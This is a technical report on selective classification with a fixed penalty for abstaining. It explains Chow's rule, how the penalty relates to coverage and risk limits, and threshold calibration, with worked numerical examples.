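# Selective classification with a fixed penalty for abstaining

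## What is the penalised loss, and when does it tell a classifier to abstain?

A selective classifier can abstain, which means declining to label an input. An ordinary classifier labels every input, however unclear, so a digit reader returns some digit even for a smudge. A selective classifier can leave the smudge to a person or a slower test. Engineers have long called this "classification with a reject option". Abstaining prevents errors but also loses some answers that would have been right, so whoever builds the system has to decide how many lost answers a prevented error is worth. The penalised loss expresses that decision as one number, c. The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and a fixed penalty c for every abstention.

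The idea grew out of work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow worked out the decision rule in 1957 and returned to it in 1970; *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers. Much of today's vocabulary comes from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which defines a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f gives the answer and g determines whether the classifier answers the input x or abstains. In general, g(x) is the probability of answering, so the classifier may decide at random whether to answer. Usually g(x) is either 1 (answer) or 0 (abstain).

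### Ten inputs

Suppose a classifier reads ten handwritten digits. The table gives each digit's conditional risk r(x), the probability that the classifier's answer on that input is wrong. The example assumes we know r(x) exactly, though in practice nobody does. The rows run from the clearest digit to the least clear. In each row, the columns from coverage onwards show the result of answering that digit and all those above it, and abstaining on the rest.

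| Input | r(x) | Answer | Coverage φ | Joint error | Selective risk | Loss at c = 0.2 | Loss at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.02 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.04 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.08 | right | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.15 | right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | **0.10** | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
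| 7 | 0.35 | right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.45 | right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.14 | **0.22** |
| 9 | 0.70 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.90 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Coverage, written φ, is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. Joint error is the share of all inputs that it answers and gets wrong. Selective risk is the average loss on the answered inputs only, so it equals joint error divided by coverage and is undefined at zero coverage. In row 8 the classifier answers eight digits and misreads one, so joint error is 1/10 and selective risk is 1/8. Plotting selective risk against coverage for each row gives the risk-coverage curve, which is jagged here because there are only ten outcomes. If we use the conditional risks instead of the outcomes, the curve climbs steadily, from 0.06 at half coverage to 0.175 at coverage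 0.8 and 0.30 at full coverage.

The penalised loss is

L(f, g) = E[error and answered] + c (1 − φ),

that is, joint error plus c times the share of abstentions. For row 8 at c = 0.2 it comes to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14. A classifier that abstains on everything pays exactly c, and one that answers everything pays its ordinary error rate, 0.30 here, whatever the price. At c = 0.2 the cheapest policy in the table is to answer five digits. At c = 0.6 it is to answer eight.

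The formula uses joint error, which is an average over all inputs, so we can decide separately for each input whether to answer. If it used selective risk instead, the value of answering one digit would depend on how many others the classifier answered. For example, going from row 6 to row 7 adds one correct answer. Joint error stays at 0.1 because the classifier has made no new mistake, but selective risk drops from 0.167 to 0.143 because its denominator has grown.

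### Chow's rule

Take a single input x. With probability g(x) the classifier answers, at an expected cost of r(x); otherwise it pays c. The expected cost on x is

g(x) r(x) + (1 − g(x)) c = c + g(x) (r(x) − c).

The penalised loss is the average of this expression over the inputs. The choices made at one input don't affect the expression at any other, so minimising it at each input minimises the loss. The classifier f affects the expression only through r(x), so it should return the most probable label, which makes r(x) equal to 1 minus the largest class probability. The selector g multiplies r(x) − c, which is negative when r(x) is below c. The best selector therefore follows Chow's rule, setting g(x) to 1 (answer) when r(x) is below c and to 0 (abstain) when r(x) is above c.

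When r(x) equals c, predicting and abstaining have the same expected loss. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that either choice is optimal in this case, so with a fixed penalty the classifier never needs to randomise.

The rule's expected loss on each input is the smaller of r(x) and c, so the lowest possible penalised loss is the average of min(r(x), c). For the ten digits at c = 0.2, the five smallest risks sum to 0.30 and the five abstentions add 0.2 each, which gives an average of 0.13. At c = 0.6 the average is 0.26. The losses in the table, 0.10 and 0.22, are slightly lower because the classifier happened to make slightly fewer errors than the probabilities predicted.

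Every input that the classifier answers has r(x) of at most c, so their average, the selective risk, is also at most c. Someone who can tolerate 5 per cent errors among the answers can set c = 0.05 and will stay within that limit if the probabilities are right. The bound is often loose. For example, at c = 0.2 the five digits answered have an average risk of only 0.06.

With two classes, Chow's rule becomes a pair of cut-offs on p, the probability of the positive class. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) has the classifier answer "positive" if p is above 1 − c, answer "negative" if p is below c, and abstain in between. At c = 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so a method can follow the rule without estimating p exactly.

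Chow's 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, works out what this means for a continuous measurement. Take two equally common classes whose measurements follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₂, μ₁ being the larger. The classifier abstains inside a band around the midpoint of the two means, and the band extends on each side by

σ² / (μ₁ − μ₂) × ln(1/c − 1).

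If the means lie two standard deviations apart, a penalty of c = 0.5 gives an abstention band of zero width, so the classifier answers every input and gets 15.9 per cent wrong. At c = 0.25 the band extends 0.55σ to each side of the midpoint between the means. The classifier abstains on 26.5 per cent of inputs, and its joint error (the share of all inputs that it answers incorrectly) falls to 6.1 per cent. At c = 0.1 it abstains on 52.1 per cent and its joint error is 1.8 per cent, which gives a selective risk (the error rate on the inputs it answers) of about 3.7 per cent.

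Coverage does not always change so smoothly with the penalty c. In Chow's other example, one class is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the other, equally common, over the interval from 0.5 to 2.5. Where they overlap, between 0.5 and 1, the narrower class is twice as likely as the wider one, so r(x) is 1/3; everywhere else it is zero. If c is below 1/3, the classifier abstains on the whole overlap, which is three eighths of all inputs, and makes no errors. If c is above 1/3, it answers every input and misclassifies one eighth of them. Coverage therefore stays at five eighths as c rises from 0.05 to 0.33, then jumps to 1 by the time c reaches 0.34.

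### Prices too high to matter

If the penalty c is above 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of classes, the classifier never abstains and the penalised loss is just the ordinary error rate. The class probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/k and r(x) is at most 1 − 1/k, which it reaches when all k classes are equally likely. Even then, answering has a lower expected loss than abstaining.

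For ten digits the ceiling is 0.9, which is also r(x) for the last digit in the table. For two classes it is 0.5, since a coin flip is wrong half the time, so abstaining is never worthwhile at a higher penalty. If the penalty is zero, abstaining on every input gives a loss of zero.

### Losses that do more than count errors

Nothing in the derivation required a wrong answer to cost exactly 1. Let ℓ(y, ŷ) be the loss from answering ŷ when the truth is y. Then r(x) becomes the smallest expected loss that any answer can achieve on x,

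r(x) = min over ŷ of Σ p(y | x) ℓ(y, ŷ),

with the sum running over the possible truths y. The rest of the argument goes through word for word. Franc and colleagues state the rule in this general form: give the answer with the least expected loss, unless that loss exceeds the price.

The choice of loss can change which inputs the classifier answers. Suppose it grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 3. One patient is equally likely to be grade 1 or 2, and another is equally likely to be grade 0 or 3. If the loss only counts errors, both patients have a conditional risk of 0.5, so the classifier treats them the same way at every penalty except 0.5, where the tie could be broken differently for each. If the loss is instead the number of grades by which the answer misses, the first patient's risk is still 0.5, but the second's is 1.5, because every possible answer misses by 1.5 grades on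 average. With a penalty of 1, the classifier answers for the first patient and abstains on the second. The penalty is now in units of the loss (here, grades), and the ceiling of 1 − 1/k, which would be 0.75 for four grades, no longer applies, since the classifier can abstain at a penalty of 1.

Chow's 1957 paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, already considers unequal errors, remarking that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The penalty for abstaining can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) makes it a function of the input, c(x), and the abstention rule still holds because each input is a separate decision. The same paper extends the penalised loss from labels to numerical predictions. Under squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean and its expected loss is the conditional variance,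 so the optimal rule is to abstain where the variance is greater than c(x).

### Points in place of prices

Examiners usually think in points. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, where t is some number between 0 and 1. A classifier that is right with probability p = 1 − r(x) can expect, if it answers,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p > t, so t is a confidence threshold, and answering is better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above it. Since p > t is equivalent to r(x) < 1 − t, the scoring rule leads to the same decisions as a penalised loss with c = 1 − t.

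The loss and the score lead to the same decisions, and for a fixed c they also rank all classifiers in the same order. On each of the three outcomes, the score equals 1 − loss/c. A right answer has loss 0 and scores 1, an abstention has loss c and scores 0, and a wrong answer has loss 1 and scores 1 − 1/c, which is −t/(1 − t). A classifier with average loss L therefore has an average score of 1 − L/c, which falls as L rises.

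The third way to state the same preference is the cost ratio K, the number of abstentions that one error is worth: K = 1/c = 1/(1 − t). The ten digits give these results when the classifier follows Chow's rule:

| t | c | K | Points for a wrong answer | Digits answered | Total score | Penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 8 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 0.125 |
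| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | −9 | 4 | 4 | 0.06 |

K is always one more than the deduction for a wrong answer, because abstaining forgoes the point that a right answer would have earned. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Compared with a right answer, an abstention is one point worse and an error is ten points worse, so one error is as bad as ten abstentions.

At t = 0.9 the classifier also abstains on the fifth digit. Its answer would have been right and would have raised its final score from four points to five. Abstaining was still correct, because the chance of being right was 0.85, below the threshold, and the expected score from answering was (0.85 − 0.9)/0.1 = −0.5.

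Older multiple-choice tests with five options often took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. Setting t/(1 − t) = 1/4 gives t = 0.2 and c = 0.8, which is exactly the ceiling 1 − 1/5. A candidate with no idea breaks even on average by guessing, and a candidate with even a slight idea should answer, so the penalty removes the expected gain from blind guessing without discouraging anyone from answering.

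Real costs seldom arrive as 0, c and 1. Chow (1970) gives the conversion. If a right answer costs W_c, an abstention W_r and an error W_e, the price is

c = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

Suppose a bank loses 20 dollars on a misread cheque and pays a clerk 1 dollar to read one. If a correct reading costs nothing, c is 1/20 = 0.05. If each correct reading earns the bank 50 cents, W_c is −0.5 and c rises to 1.5/20.5, about 0.073, because abstaining also gives up that income.

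The early papers use the letter t for different quantities. In Chow's 1970 paper, t is the penalty for abstaining, called c here. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, cite the same rule but use t for the confidence threshold, as this report does, so the classifier abstains when the largest class probability is below t.

### Where the rule came from

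The 1957 system read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, but worn printing and noise in the device distorted it. Chow proposed one channel per character, each computing the expected loss of naming that character given the signal, and one more channel computing the expected loss of abstaining. The machine then took the action with the smallest expected loss. Abstaining was therefore treated as another possible answer, with its own column of losses. Chow also derived the rule that minimises error for a given share of abstentions, and it has the same form.

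All of this assumed that the designer knew how often each character occurs and how noise distorts it, and Chow conceded that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain. Under the same assumption, the 1970 paper showed how to estimate the joint error without checking any answers. Let R(s) be the share of inputs on which the classifier abstains when the penalty is s. The lowest penalised loss at penalty c is then the area under R(s) from 0 to c, and subtracting c × R(c) leaves the joint error. For the ten digits at c = 0.2, the area is 0.13 and c × R(c) is 0.10, so the expected joint error is 0.03, which matches the sum of the five smallest risks divided by ten. Chow thought this useful because finding a machine's errors took human inspection, whereas the machine could count its own abstentions. The estimate depends on the probabilities being right, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving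 Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when they contain estimation errors.

El-Yaniv and Wiener present the cost model alongside two others, which they credit to a 2005 paper by Tadeusz Pietraszek. In one, the classifier answers as many inputs as it can while keeping its risk within a fixed limit. In the other, it minimises risk while keeping coverage above a fixed minimum, which is close to the second problem Chow solved in 1957. Franc and colleagues later proved that all three models lead to the same kind of optimal strategy.

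## How does a penalty replace a limit on coverage?

Often nobody can say what an abstention costs, but somebody knows how many abstentions the organisation can handle. A clerk who reads the cheques that a machine declines gets through only so many a day. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, have this sort of bottleneck in mind when they let a classifier abstain free of charge on up to a fixed share of inputs. Franc and colleagues point to a difficulty over units. An error may harm a patient while an abstention takes up an hour of a specialist's time, and c has to convert one into the other. People in this position tend to set a limit instead of a price, which gives three problems:

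- **Price.** Given c, minimise the penalised loss, joint error + c (1 − φ).
- **Coverage limit.** Given ω, minimise selective risk while keeping coverage at ω or more.
- **Risk limit.** Given λ, maximise coverage while keeping selective risk at λ or less.

Pietraszek called the coverage limit the bounded-abstention model and the risk limit the bounded-improvement model. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) frames the task in terms of these two limits. Under the coverage limit, Shekhar and colleagues minimise joint error instead of the selective risk in the list above. The solution is the same, because at a coverage of exactly ω, selective risk is joint error divided by the constant ω, and going above ω only adds riskier answers.

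The three problems have solutions of the same form, although the limits look harder to work with than the penalty. The classifier can decide on each input separately under a penalty, but under a limit its decisions depend on each other, because answering one input lets it abstain on another.

### One rule for three problems

Franc and colleagues prove that each problem has an optimal solution that combines the Bayes classifier, which gives the answer with the least expected loss, with a threshold s on the conditional risk r(x). The classifier answers when r(x) is below s and abstains when it is above. When r(x) equals s, it may have to choose at random whether to answer. Only s and the probability of answering in that case differ between the problems. In the table, A is the share of inputs with r(x) below s, m is their average risk, and B is the share of inputs with r(x) equal to s.

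| Given | Threshold s | Chance of answering when r(x) = s |
|---|---|---|
| Price c | c | any |
| Coverage limit ω | the smallest s for which inputs with r(x) ≤ s make up at least a share ω | (ω − A) / B |
| Risk limit λ | the largest s for which inputs with r(x) < s have an average risk of at most λ | A (λ − m) / (B (s − λ)) |

If no inputs fall exactly on the threshold, B is zero and the classifier doesn't need to flip a coin. If the average risk over all inputs is at most λ, the classifier answers every input.

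Choosing f is the easy part of the proof. For any pair (f, g) that meets the risk limit, replacing f with the Bayes classifier lowers the risk at each answered input or leaves it the same, so the new pair still meets the limit. Coverage doesn't change because it depends only on g. The same replacement works under a coverage limit. On inputs where g abstains, f can return anything.

Under a coverage limit, the optimal g uses a threshold on risk because otherwise swapping inputs could lower its joint error. If g abstains on some inputs with a risk of 0.1 and answers an equal share of inputs with a risk of 0.3, swapping the two groups lowers joint error without changing coverage, so g wasn't optimal. Once no such swap remains, no answered input has a higher risk than an input on which g abstains.

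The risk limit keeps the average r(x) over answered inputs at or below λ. Each answered input with r(x) below λ adds λ − r(x) of slack, and each one with r(x) above λ uses up r(x) − λ. To answer as many inputs as possible, a classifier should answer every input with r(x) below λ, then the rest in increasing order of risk until the slack runs out. When the limit binds, the last inputs answered have risk above λ, so the cutoff s is also above λ.

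Franc and colleagues show that for any fixed classifier f, such as one already trained, the best g is a threshold on f's own conditional risk, so the threshold result doesn't require f to be the Bayes classifier.

### The price is a slope

The link between c and ω comes from G(φ), the least joint error that any selective classifier can achieve at coverage φ. A classifier achieves this minimum by ranking the inputs from lowest to highest conditional risk and answering the first fraction φ of them. Increasing coverage by a small amount dφ adds the next inputs in the ranking, which raises joint error by their conditional risk times dφ. The slope of G at φ is therefore the conditional risk of the last input accepted. This risk never falls as φ grows, so G is convex.

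The lowest penalised loss is the minimum over φ of

G(φ) + c (1 − φ).

One more answer adds less in errors than it removes in abstention penalties where the slope of G is below c, and more where the slope is above c. The minimum is therefore where the slope equals c or jumps from below c to above it.

The penalty c is a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on coverage. To minimise joint error G(φ) while keeping coverage φ at least ω, we can add a penalty μ for each unit of missing coverage. We then minimise G(φ) + μ(ω − φ), which differs from the penalised loss only by a constant when μ = c. Raising the coverage limit by one percentage point raises joint error by about c percentage points.

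Chow derives the same slope by counting abstentions, in a 1970 paper that Agrawala reprints. If the penalty drops from c to c − Δ, the classifier also abstains on the inputs whose risk lies between those two values. If these make up a share δ of all inputs, joint error falls by at least (c − Δ) δ and at most c δ. As Δ shrinks to zero, the reduction approaches c errors per additional abstention. On Chow's curve of joint error against abstentions, the first abstentions therefore remove the most errors, at most 1 − 1/k each with k classes, and the rate falls towards zero as abstentions increase. Chow remarks that this agrees with practice, where removing the last errors takes a great many abstentions.

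In the previous section's example with two normal classes, abstaining more often removed fewer errors per added abstention. Lowering the penalty from 0.5 to 0.25 raised the abstention rate from 0 to 26.5% and removed an average of 0.37 errors per abstention. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.1 raised the rate by another 25.6 percentage points and removed only 0.17 errors per added abstention. Each average lies between the starting and ending penalties.

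Selective risk is an average over all the answers, whereas c is the risk of the marginal one. Write R(φ) for the least selective risk at coverage φ. Joint error is φ R(φ), and differentiating it gives

c = R(φ) + φ R′(φ).

The penalty c exceeds the selective risk by the coverage times the slope of the risk-coverage curve, so the selective risk stays below c, often far below.

### A worked example

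Suppose r(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, as it might be with two classes and inputs of every degree of difficulty. With a penalty c of at most 1/2, the classifier answers the inputs with r(x) below c, which make up a fraction 2c of all inputs and have an average risk of c/2. The joint error is the product of these, c², and the penalised loss is c² + c(1 − 2c) = c − c².

| Price c | Coverage | Joint error | Selective risk | Penalised loss |
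|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.0475 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the row for c = 0.2, a coverage limit of 0.4 gives the same classifier as the penalty, because the safest 40 per cent of inputs are those with r(x) up to 0.2. A risk limit of 0.1 also gives this classifier. Weighted by probability, inputs with risks from 0 to 0.1 fall below the limit by a total of 0.01, and inputs with risks from 0.1 to s exceed it by a total of (s − 0.1)². The two totals are equal at s = 0.2.

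In terms of G, joint error at coverage φ is φ²/4, and its slope is φ/2, or 0.2 at φ = 0.4. Raising coverage from 0.40 to 0.41 raises joint error from 0.0400 to 0.0420, an increase of about a fifth of the extra coverage.

Confusing the marginal risk with the average risk lowers coverage here. Someone who will accept 10 per cent errors among the answers, and therefore sets c = 0.1, gets a selective risk of 5 per cent and a coverage of 0.2. Setting c = 0.2 would have given the accepted 10 per cent and doubled the number of answers.

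El-Yaniv and Wiener draw the penalised loss as contour lines over the plane of risk and coverage. The loss equals L along the curve R = c − (c − L)/φ. For c = 0.2 and L = 0.16, this curve is R = 0.2 − 0.04/φ. It touches the example's risk-coverage curve, the straight line R = φ/4, at φ = 0.4 without crossing it. If the vertical axis shows joint error instead of selective risk, the contours become parallel straight lines of slope c.

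### What the conversion needs

Converting ω into c requires knowing how the risks are distributed. In the example, c = ω/2 only because the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1/2. Shekhar and colleagues note that their coverage-limited classifier coincides with the fixed-penalty one when the distribution has no jump at the threshold, except that the learner must estimate the threshold from data. For the same reason, *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025), which lets a model abstain from saying which of two items ranks higher, calls the penalty and the coverage limit not directly comparable in practice. In theory one can be converted into the other, but someone who trains one system with a penalty of 0.2 and another with a coverage limit of 0.4 has no reason to expect the same balance of errors and abstentions from both.

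Hellman and Raviv prove an inequality for two classes that allows a rough conversion from the penalty c to coverage, using only the error rate e at full coverage. Every input on which the classifier abstains has a risk of at least c, so e is at least c times the share of abstentions, and the classifier abstains on at most a share e/c of inputs. A classifier with 2 per cent errors at full coverage and a penalty of 0.2 will answer at least 90 per cent of inputs. The argument holds for any distribution and any number of classes. The bound is useless when e is larger than c, as in the example at c = 0.2, where e is 0.25.

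The three problems also respond differently when the classifier changes. Suppose better training halves every risk in the example, so that r(x) now runs evenly from 0 to 1/4. With a penalty of 0.2 or a risk limit of 0.1, coverage rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and selective risk stays at 0.1. With a coverage limit of 0.4, coverage stays at 0.4 and selective risk falls to 0.05. The threshold also falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so one error now counts as much as ten abstentions instead of five. That is reasonable if the limit was set because a clerk will be at the desk anyway. If the limit was based on a guess at the right penalty for abstaining, the improved training has unintentionally halved that penalty.

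A coverage limit requires less of the classifier's probabilities than a penalty does, because inputs only need to be ranked by their risk r(x). Franc and colleagues call any score that gives this ranking a proper uncertainty score. With such a score, someone can answer the 40 per cent of a batch with the lowest scores, without labels and without knowing what the score means. A penalty has to be compared with the value of r(x) itself.

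Suppose the classifier in the original example is overconfident and reports half of each true risk. Under the coverage limit, it answers the same inputs as before. With a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, it answers whenever the reported risk is below 0.2, which means whenever the true risk is below 0.4. Its coverage is then 0.8, its joint error is 0.16 and its loss is 0.20. With accurate risk estimates, its loss would be 0.16. Abstaining on everything also gives a loss of 0.20, so the overconfident classifier does no better than one that never answers.

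For a given classifier and score, the risk-coverage curve contains the solutions for all coverage limits. Franc and colleagues use this to interpret the area under the curve, a common summary of how well a selective classifier works, as the expected selective risk when the coverage limit is drawn at random between 0 and 1. This average is 0.125 in the example. If a user knows the penalty for abstaining, most of the average concerns coverages they will never use.

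### Why a limit can need a coin

Suppose a classifier receives two kinds of input, and inputs of the same kind are indistinguishable. The risk r(x) is 0.05 for 60 per cent of inputs and 0.3 for the other 40 per cent. A deterministic threshold can then only give a coverage of 0, 0.6 or 1. If coverage must be at least 0.8, a classifier that cannot randomize has to answer every input, and its selective risk is 0.15.

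With a coin, the classifier answers all the safer inputs and half of the riskier ones, since the table's formula gives (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5. The joint error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.09, and dividing by the coverage of 0.8 gives a selective risk of 0.1125. A risk limit of 0.1125 leads to the same coin. Without a coin, the classifier would have to stop at a coverage of 0.6 to meet that limit.

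Shekhar and colleagues prove that, for two classes, a coin of this kind is enough for any distribution. Chow's 1957 solution needs no coin because it implicitly assumes that risks vary continuously. The choice doesn't have to be random, since the conditions that Franc and colleagues derive fix only the share of borderline inputs that the classifier answers. If those inputs have serial numbers unrelated to risk, for example, answering the even-numbered ones works as well as tossing a fair coin.

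G now consists of two straight pieces, with slope 0.05 up to a coverage of 0.6 and slope 0.3 after that. Any price between 0.05 and 0.3 gives a coverage of 0.6, and any price above 0.3 gives full coverage. At exactly 0.3, the loss is 0.15 at every coverage from 0.6 to 1. A coverage limit of 0.8 therefore has a matching price, as the theorems imply, but that price alone doesn't determine the coverage, and someone still has to choose the randomisation probability that gives 0.8. The same happens in Chow's example of two overlapping uniform classes. Randomising on the overlap fills in the straight line between the example's two deterministic points, and the slope of that line is 1/3, the risk in the overlap.

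Every point on such a line has the same penalised loss, so deciding by coin flip whether to abstain never lowers it. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* for models that answer with a set of likely outcomes. The result lets them train a selector that takes any value between 0 and 1, which suits gradient methods, since with unlimited data the optimum is still a yes-or-no rule.

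### Charging for abstentions on top of selective risk

A natural-looking alternative is to add the charge to the selective risk and minimise

R(φ) + μ (1 − φ).

This fails in the uniform example. Selective risk is φ/4, so the objective is μ + φ (1/4 − μ), a straight line in φ. If μ is below 1/4, answering more raises the objective, so the best coverage is as close to zero as possible. If μ is above 1/4, answering more lowers the objective, so the classifier should answer everything. At μ = 0.2, the objective is about 0.20 for coverage near zero, 0.22 for coverage 0.4 and 0.25 for full coverage. No value of μ makes 0.4 the only best coverage, though all coverages tie when μ is exactly 1/4.

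The problem comes from dividing by coverage. Setting the derivative to zero gives R′(φ) = μ, so by the earlier formula for the slope, the last accepted input has a risk of R(φ) + μφ. The threshold for one input thus depends on how many others the classifier answers and how risky they are. In the uniform example, the last accepted risk is φ/2 and the average is φ/4, so the condition becomes φ/4 = μφ, which holds at every coverage if μ = 1/4 and at no positive coverage otherwise.

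The contours of this objective are straight lines in the plane of selective risk and coverage, so minimising it can single out a coverage only where the risk-coverage curve is strictly convex. G is always convex when f and g can be chosen freely, but dividing it by φ can destroy the convexity. The ten digits of the previous section have a nearly convex risk-coverage curve, and as μ increases the best coverage steps through every value from 0.1 to 1 except 0.6. In the example with two kinds of input, the curve is concave between 0.6 and 1. At μ = 1/4 those two coverages both score 0.15, while coverage 0.8, reached by tossing the coin, has a worse score of 0.1625. The coin therefore doesn't make the intermediate coverages optimal here, although they were as good as any under the penalised loss at c = 0.3.

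Minimising selective risk under a hard lower limit on coverage is sound, but replacing that limit with a fixed penalty for each abstention causes problems. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained on selective risk, instead penalises coverage only when it falls below a target.

### When the classifier comes from a restricted class

The theorems assume that g can be any function of the input and that f is either the Bayes classifier or fixed in advance. A learning algorithm usually picks f and g from some limited family, and then the lowest joint error, as a function of coverage, may not be convex.

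Suppose the selector can use only one measurement x, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and can answer only when x is below a cut-off. Let the risk be 0.04 for x up to 0.5, 0.3 from there to 0.7, and 0.2 beyond 0.7. As the cut-off increases, joint error reaches 0.02 at coverage 0.5, 0.08 at coverage 0.7 and 0.14 at coverage 1. The slope of joint error against coverage rises from 0.04 to 0.3, then falls to 0.2.

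With a coverage limit of 0.7, the best cut-off is 0.7 and selective risk is 0.114. No penalty makes that cut-off the best choice. The cut-off with the lowest expected loss is 0.5 for penalties between 0.04 and 0.24, and 1 for penalties above 0.24. At a penalty of 0.24, those two cut-offs each have an expected loss of 0.14, compared with 0.152 for the cut-off at 0.7. A selector not restricted to a cut-off would answer the inputs above 0.7 before those between 0.5 and 0.7, and this mismatch between the limit and the penalty would not arise.

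Being free to choose any g does not guarantee that a penalty can replace a coverage limit. Suppose the family contains just two classifiers. The first is always right on half of the inputs and guesses between two labels on the rest, so its risk is 0 on one half and 0.5 on the other. The second has a risk of 0.2 everywhere. If coverage must be at least 0.7, the best policy uses the first classifier to answer its good half plus another 20 per cent of inputs by guessing, for a joint error of 0.1. With a penalty c for abstaining, this policy has a total loss of 0.1 + 0.3c. That is lower than the 0.5c from answering only the good half if c is above 1/2, and lower than the 0.2 from using the second classifier on every input if c is below 1/3. No c meets both conditions, so no penalty makes this policy optimal. The problem does not arise for the Bayes classifier, which takes the best answer at each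 input separately, or for a single fixed classifier, where there is no choice between classifiers.

The failure runs in one direction only. Let (f, g) have the lowest penalised loss in some family, however restricted, with joint error J and coverage φ. Any other member, with joint error J′ and coverage φ′, has a loss at least as high, which rearranges to

J′ ≥ J + c (φ′ − φ).

If φ′ is at least φ, then J′ is at least J. The classifier with the least expected loss at penalty c therefore has the least joint error of all classifiers in the family with at least its coverage. If the family also includes the classifier that always abstains, whose loss is c, then J is at most cφ. Substituting this into the inequality shows that the chosen classifier also has the least selective risk among these classifiers. Every penalty thus gives a solution for some coverage limit, but a coverage limit may have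 no penalty that gives its solution.

Choosing at random between classifiers closes the gap. In the example with the cut-off, suppose the system uses cut-off 0.5 with probability 0.6 and cut-off 1 with probability 0.4. Average coverage is 0.7 and joint error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.068, so selective risk is 0.097, lower than the 0.114 of the best single cut-off. This mixture is again optimal for a fixed penalty, here 0.24. However, the system will sometimes answer an input and at other times abstain on an identical one.

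## How should the penalty be chosen when the cost of abstaining is unclear?

The penalised loss needs a value for c, which often nobody can supply because errors and abstentions have no common unit. El-Yaniv and Wiener report this as the usual criticism of the cost model. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with the example of choosing a penalty for when a self-driving system disengages.

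El-Yaniv and Wiener argue that a theorist needn't choose a penalty. If a learning method comes with bounds on both selective risk and coverage, the user can plug in a penalty later. If the selective risk is at most R and the coverage is at least φ, the penalised loss is at most c − φ(c − R) for every penalty c above R. For example, a risk of at most 2 per cent and a coverage of at least 70 per cent guarantee a loss of at most 0.044 at c = 0.1 and at most 0.164 at c = 0.5. However, these bounds cover only one point on the risk-coverage curve, and finding the best classifier for each penalty requires the whole curve.

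In practice, people fix a quantity they do know, such as how many cases they can review or what error rate they can tolerate. A clinic whose doctors can review 200 of every 1,000 scans needs a coverage of at least 0.8. It can meet that limit without any labels by sending the doctors the 200 scans on which the model is least confident. A tolerable error rate is harder to work with, because checking it takes labelled examples, and the error rate on a sample can differ from the true rate.

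### Meeting a cap on risk with held-out data

Trying many thresholds on held-out examples and keeping the loosest one whose error rate stays within the cap gives too optimistic an estimate of the true error rate. If a model answers 1,000 examples at a given threshold and gets 20 wrong, its true error rate could easily be 2.4 per cent, and searching many thresholds favours those that did well on the held-out examples by chance. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls the choice of threshold the central calibration problem.

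Geifman and El-Yaniv solve it for a classifier that is already trained. The user sets a cap and a tolerated probability δ that the guarantee is false. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, then searches as follows:

1. Sort the m held-out examples by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the examples at or above the threshold.
3. Find the error rate b at which a count this low would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
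4. If b is below the cap, try a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time.
5. Stop after k steps and return the last threshold with its bound b.

The search examines k thresholds and each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, so all k bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, k is 13. Certifying an error rate of at most 2 per cent then takes at least 469 answered examples, even if the classifier gets all of them right.

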